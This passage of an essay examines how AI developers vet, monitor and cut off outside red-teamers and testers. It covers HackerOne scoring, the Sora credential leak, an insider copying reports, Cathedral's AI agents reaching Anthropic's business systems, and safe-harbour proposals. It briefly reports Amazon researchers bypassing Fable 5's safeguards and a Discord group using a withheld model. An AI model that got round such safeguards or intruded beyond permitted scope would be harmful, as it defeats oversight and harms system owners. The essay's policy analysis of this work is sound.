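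An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can submit accreditation from a body such as CREST, which certifies security testers. A small firm without accreditation needs at least two certified testers, proof of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier.

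The one-year rule makes it hard to return after expulsion. A small firm that Anthropic removed would have to register a new company and wait a year, or find an existing one to act as a front. An Outlier contractor, by comparison, might replace an account for the price of a few hours' work.

OpenAI also tries to stop individuals from sharing accounts. Each person must sign up for extra account security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in and can't be copied. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a deadline of 1 September 2026, which OpenAI later extended to 1 October for existing users. The key makes it harder to sell access to a stranger online, though an owner could still mail it to a buyer or type in someone else's questions.

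Anthropic normally keeps approved users' data, though some organisations are exempt, and has people review the requests that its software flags. Reviewers can see what a user asked for but often can't tell why, because a request to probe a server looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker. For in-house and government red teams, Anthropic asks for confirmation that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. This gives Anthropic a record of the applicant's claim, but it would have to contact the system's owner to find out whether the approval was real.

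### What ends access

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Offering the model to customers without separate approval is also grounds for removal. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit, so colleagues have a reason to track the number of users.

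The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* put more at stake. An organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and a false statement on its application counts as a serious breach of contract. OpenAI can end access without a refund. Except for some government bodies, the organisation also promises to cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties if anyone misuses its access. This promise works like a bond with no upfront payment. It gives a university with a large endowment a strong reason to watch its staff, but a researcher who takes a bribe may not have to pay any of the university's bill.

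For GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life-sciences research, OpenAI wants a named person responsible for safety and controls against misuse by insiders, according to its *Request access*. Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its Claude Fable models still block professional questions about biology and drug development, and it has enrolled only the first participants in an access programme it is building with the US government.

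Honest users can lose access too. OpenAI removed some individuals from the Blue tier to correct a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described getting into Anthropic's programme instantly but failing OpenAI's, even though the identity check had succeeded. Support couldn't escalate the case. One post can't show how often two companies reach opposite decisions about the same person.

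Vetting also does not stop people who never apply. In April 2026 a group on the chat service Discord, whose members had no standing with Anthropic to lose, began using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The group kept its access for weeks, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

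### Scores and private invitations

Bug-bounty platforms had rated outside researchers on their records for years before AI companies began using the platforms. On HackerOne, one of the largest, a company posts rules and rewards, researchers send in reports, and somebody checks each one. HackerOne adds 7 points to a researcher's reputation for a report that leads to a fix, and deducts 5 for one that doesn't apply and 10 for spam. A researcher's average per report is called Signal. Someone with eight reports that led to fixes and two that didn't apply has a total of 46 points and a Signal of 4.6. Another score, Impact, reflects how serious the rewarded faults were.

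Companies can restrict who reports to them based on Signal, and the platform uses the scores to decide whom to invite to private programmes. Newcomers can earn invitations by solving practice puzzles. These invitations are valuable because fewer people search private programmes, so someone else is less likely to have already reported the same fault. The scores are harder to inflate than approval ratings on Mechanical Turk, since companies can usually reproduce a reported fault and gain nothing by paying for a false one.

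It is hard to find good public evidence on whether a high score predicts that a researcher's next report will be valid. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) uses a theoretical model to compare ways of discouraging invalid reports, but a company can't learn from a model how well HackerOne's scores work. Simply comparing high and low scorers would be misleading, because high scorers get into private programmes where it is easier to produce a valid report. A platform could test the scores by inviting a random sample of low scorers to the same private programme as high scorers and having staff judge all the reports without seeing the researchers' names.

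A team of only proven people may also miss faults. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found that each researcher in HackerOne's public programmes could expect to discover only a limited number of faults in any one programme. New people bring different skills and habits, which supports OpenAI's preference for new perspectives.

### Invited artists open Sora to the public

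On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a web page where anyone could use Sora through the artists' credentials. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a rich company, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they shared it. About three hours later, OpenAI suspended early access for the whole group. The company said taking part was voluntary and artists had no obligation to give feedback.

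The artists had little to lose. OpenAI wasn't paying them, and it released Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December, so even a permanent ban from the test would have taken away less than two weeks of exclusive use. Those who wanted to protest had also done so before OpenAI could respond, and losing their place in the programme may even have strengthened their case.

Revocation worked well as a technical measure. Sora ran on OpenAI's computers, so the public could no longer make videos with it once the company cut the connection. If the artists had held a copy of the model, OpenAI could have done almost nothing to stop its use. Revocation could not recall the letter or the videos people had already posted.

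The suspension also affected artists who had nothing to do with the leak, much as a desk rejection affects innocent co-authors. OpenAI may not have known at first whose credentials were being used, in which case suspending everyone's access was the quickest way to stop the leak. If each tester had separate credentials and a limit on how many videos they could make, a company could cut off one person without affecting the rest.

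### An insider at HackerOne

According to HackerOne's own account, in 2022 an employee who checked incoming reports for its customers copied some of them and resubmitted them to the customers under another name, hoping for a second reward. The employee had access from 4 April to 23 June, contacted seven customers, and collected several bounties.

On 22 June, one customer noticed that a report sent to it outside the platform closely resembled an earlier one, and that the sender was using threatening language. HackerOne checked its logs and found that only one employee had opened every report that customers suspected had been copied. It cut off that employee's access the next day and dismissed them a week later.

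The employee risked a salary, a career in an industry that depends on trust, and possibly criminal prosecution. Those risks should have outweighed several bounties for anyone who expected to get caught, so the employee probably thought the chance was small. The scheme was easy to detect because it worked only if the employee sent the stolen report to the company that already had the original. Someone who sold the reports to criminals would have left the same log entries, but no customer would have received a duplicate and asked HackerOne to investigate.

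Removing the employee stopped further copying, but anyone who already knew about the faults, including the employee, could still use or sell them until the affected companies fixed them. Vetting the researchers who send in reports wouldn't have helped, but a platform can limit this risk by letting each employee open only the reports assigned to them.

### Cathedral in Anthropic's business systems

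Cathedral is a cybersecurity start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026, as part of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, it told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through business software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to a draft report reviewed by the Washington Post and summarised in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

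Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customer contact details. It said they didn't reach users' conversations, source code or the model, and that they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, as good research practice requires, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

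The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 require researchers to go no further than needed to prove a fault, to keep no data, and to report any data they see by accident. Researchers must also label their traffic with their HackerOne name, which lets Anthropic distinguish registered testers from attackers and connect each action to a person. But the company can't see what researchers have saved on their own computers, and researchers can honestly disagree about how far they need to go. One might think that listing the names of ten files proves the fault, while another might open a file to show how sensitive it is.

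A ban from the bounty programme would hardly have hurt Cathedral. It has raised $160 million from investors, who value it at $1.4 billion, and had recently won contracts from three federal agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Post that the company wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI companies. A start-up that sells cyber-defence to the government could gain far more from that attention than from a bounty. Cathedral had more to fear from a lawsuit, or from a reputation among future clients for overstepping, than from a ban.

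凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that the company cut off access the same day. It also switched off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed their fixes. These steps could stop Cathedral and anyone else from using the same route, and Anthropic found no sign that others had used it. But the researchers had already read about Anthropic's salaries and job offers, and withdrawing access couldn't undo that or stop the draft report from circulating in Washington.

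Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for the Post, said the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Cathedral could have found a serious weakness and still broken the rules. But neither side was well placed to decide who was right, because Anthropic was judging the conduct of people who had just embarrassed it, and one of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

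### When the tester depends on the tested

A company that can remove dishonest testers can also remove honest ones whose findings it dislikes. Suppose a consultancy earns $200,000 a year from testing one developer's models and believes that a harsh report would raise its chance of losing next year's contract by 20 percentage points. Softening the report is worth $40,000 in expected revenue, even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat. The consultancy is also unlikely to be caught, since readers of the final report can't see what it left out.

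OpenAI says it has published the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with outside assessors, so readers can at least see what the assessors signed. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, the company reviews drafts to keep out secret or dangerous details, but says it doesn't try to influence conclusions and never ties payment to favourable results. Those terms protect the payment for the current report but don't oblige OpenAI to hire the same assessor again.

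Testers sometimes want secrecy themselves. A bank, for example, might well prefer to keep the weaknesses in its systems private. Project Glasswing gives about 50 companies and the Pentagon access to Mythos so that they can find faults in important software. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the rules to let these partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public (Quartz, 2026). An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had asked for the original confidentiality terms, according to Tech Brew.

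Reporting a fault can also lead to other people losing access. KIRO 7 reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to DIGIT, Anthropic explained that the restrictions came after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic noted that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting. Foreign testers who find a similar fault now have a reason not to report it.

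### The safe-harbour proposal

Testers without an invitation run greater risks, because many developers' terms forbid the kind of prompting that red-teaming requires. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions may look exactly like someone who wants them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from being suspended for that research.

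The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher after getting caught. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, and that developers give anyone they suspend a reason and a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. After seeing an early draft of it, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the proposal's supporters thought the protection's scope was still unclear.

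*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, went further by proposing a standard form for reporting faults, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security holes, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it affects. A jailbreak found in one model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. The centre would also make a report harder to suppress, because the developer would no longer have the only copy.

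In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but it alone decides who qualifies. The promise does not cover keeping a researcher's account open. The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, which researchers report by email instead, so it is unclear how far the promise protects someone who tests a model's answers. HackerOne has a separate entry for an AI safe harbour in each programme's record. Anthropic's listing shows that this entry is blank for its older disclosure programme, which is now closed.

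American law only partly protects AI testers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue testers or close their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who test AI models for bias and other harms from the law against breaking digital locks. It concluded that much of what held researchers back, such as account bans, didn't come from that law.

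The European Union moved closer to the proposal with its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer promises to give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable models. The developer may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing what they find, as long as they avoid harms such as disrupting the service or misusing private data. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The code covers both promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but only for evaluators the developer has admitted.

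### Who should decide

A developer has the logs and can act quickly. Anthropic cut off Cathedral on the day it noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI closed Sora within hours, whereas an independent panel might need weeks to hear both sides. But a developer has a conflict of interest as a judge because it benefits from silencing a critic, just as an employer holding a worker's deposit benefits from finding fault.

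The penalty for misconduct would be larger if an independent body, rather than each developer, decided who loses access. For a tester who earns $20,000 a year from each of four developers, misconduct with a 10 percent chance of coming to light carries an expected loss of $2,000 in a year's income if only one developer would remove the tester. The expected loss rises to $8,000 if all four accept the body's decision to do so. This would deter misconduct more strongly, and honest testers could criticise any of the four developers without fearing that it would end their access. But a mistaken decision would cost a tester $80,000 over the year, so the body would need better evidence and a proper appeal process.

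Developers already rely on outsiders to help decide whom to admit. A CREST accreditation can support an application to Anthropic, though it doesn't guarantee approval, but Anthropic alone decides whom to remove. A developer could instead suspend someone immediately but have to justify the suspension to an outside panel within, say, ten working days, or restore access. A dangerous user would then be cut off while the panel deliberated, and a developer that wanted to punish criticism would have to produce evidence of another reason for the suspension.

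Finding an independent panel would be difficult. Many researchers at universities, the obvious choice, want cheap access to the same models, and Anthropic alone offers scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and up to $50,000 in credits per project. A government agency doesn't need the credits, but it has its own aims, and the June 2026 order excluded people for their nationality, regardless of their conduct. A panel funded by a fixed levy on all the large developers would depend less on any one of them. It could publish how many suspensions it overturned and how many came within a month of the tester reporting a serious fault.
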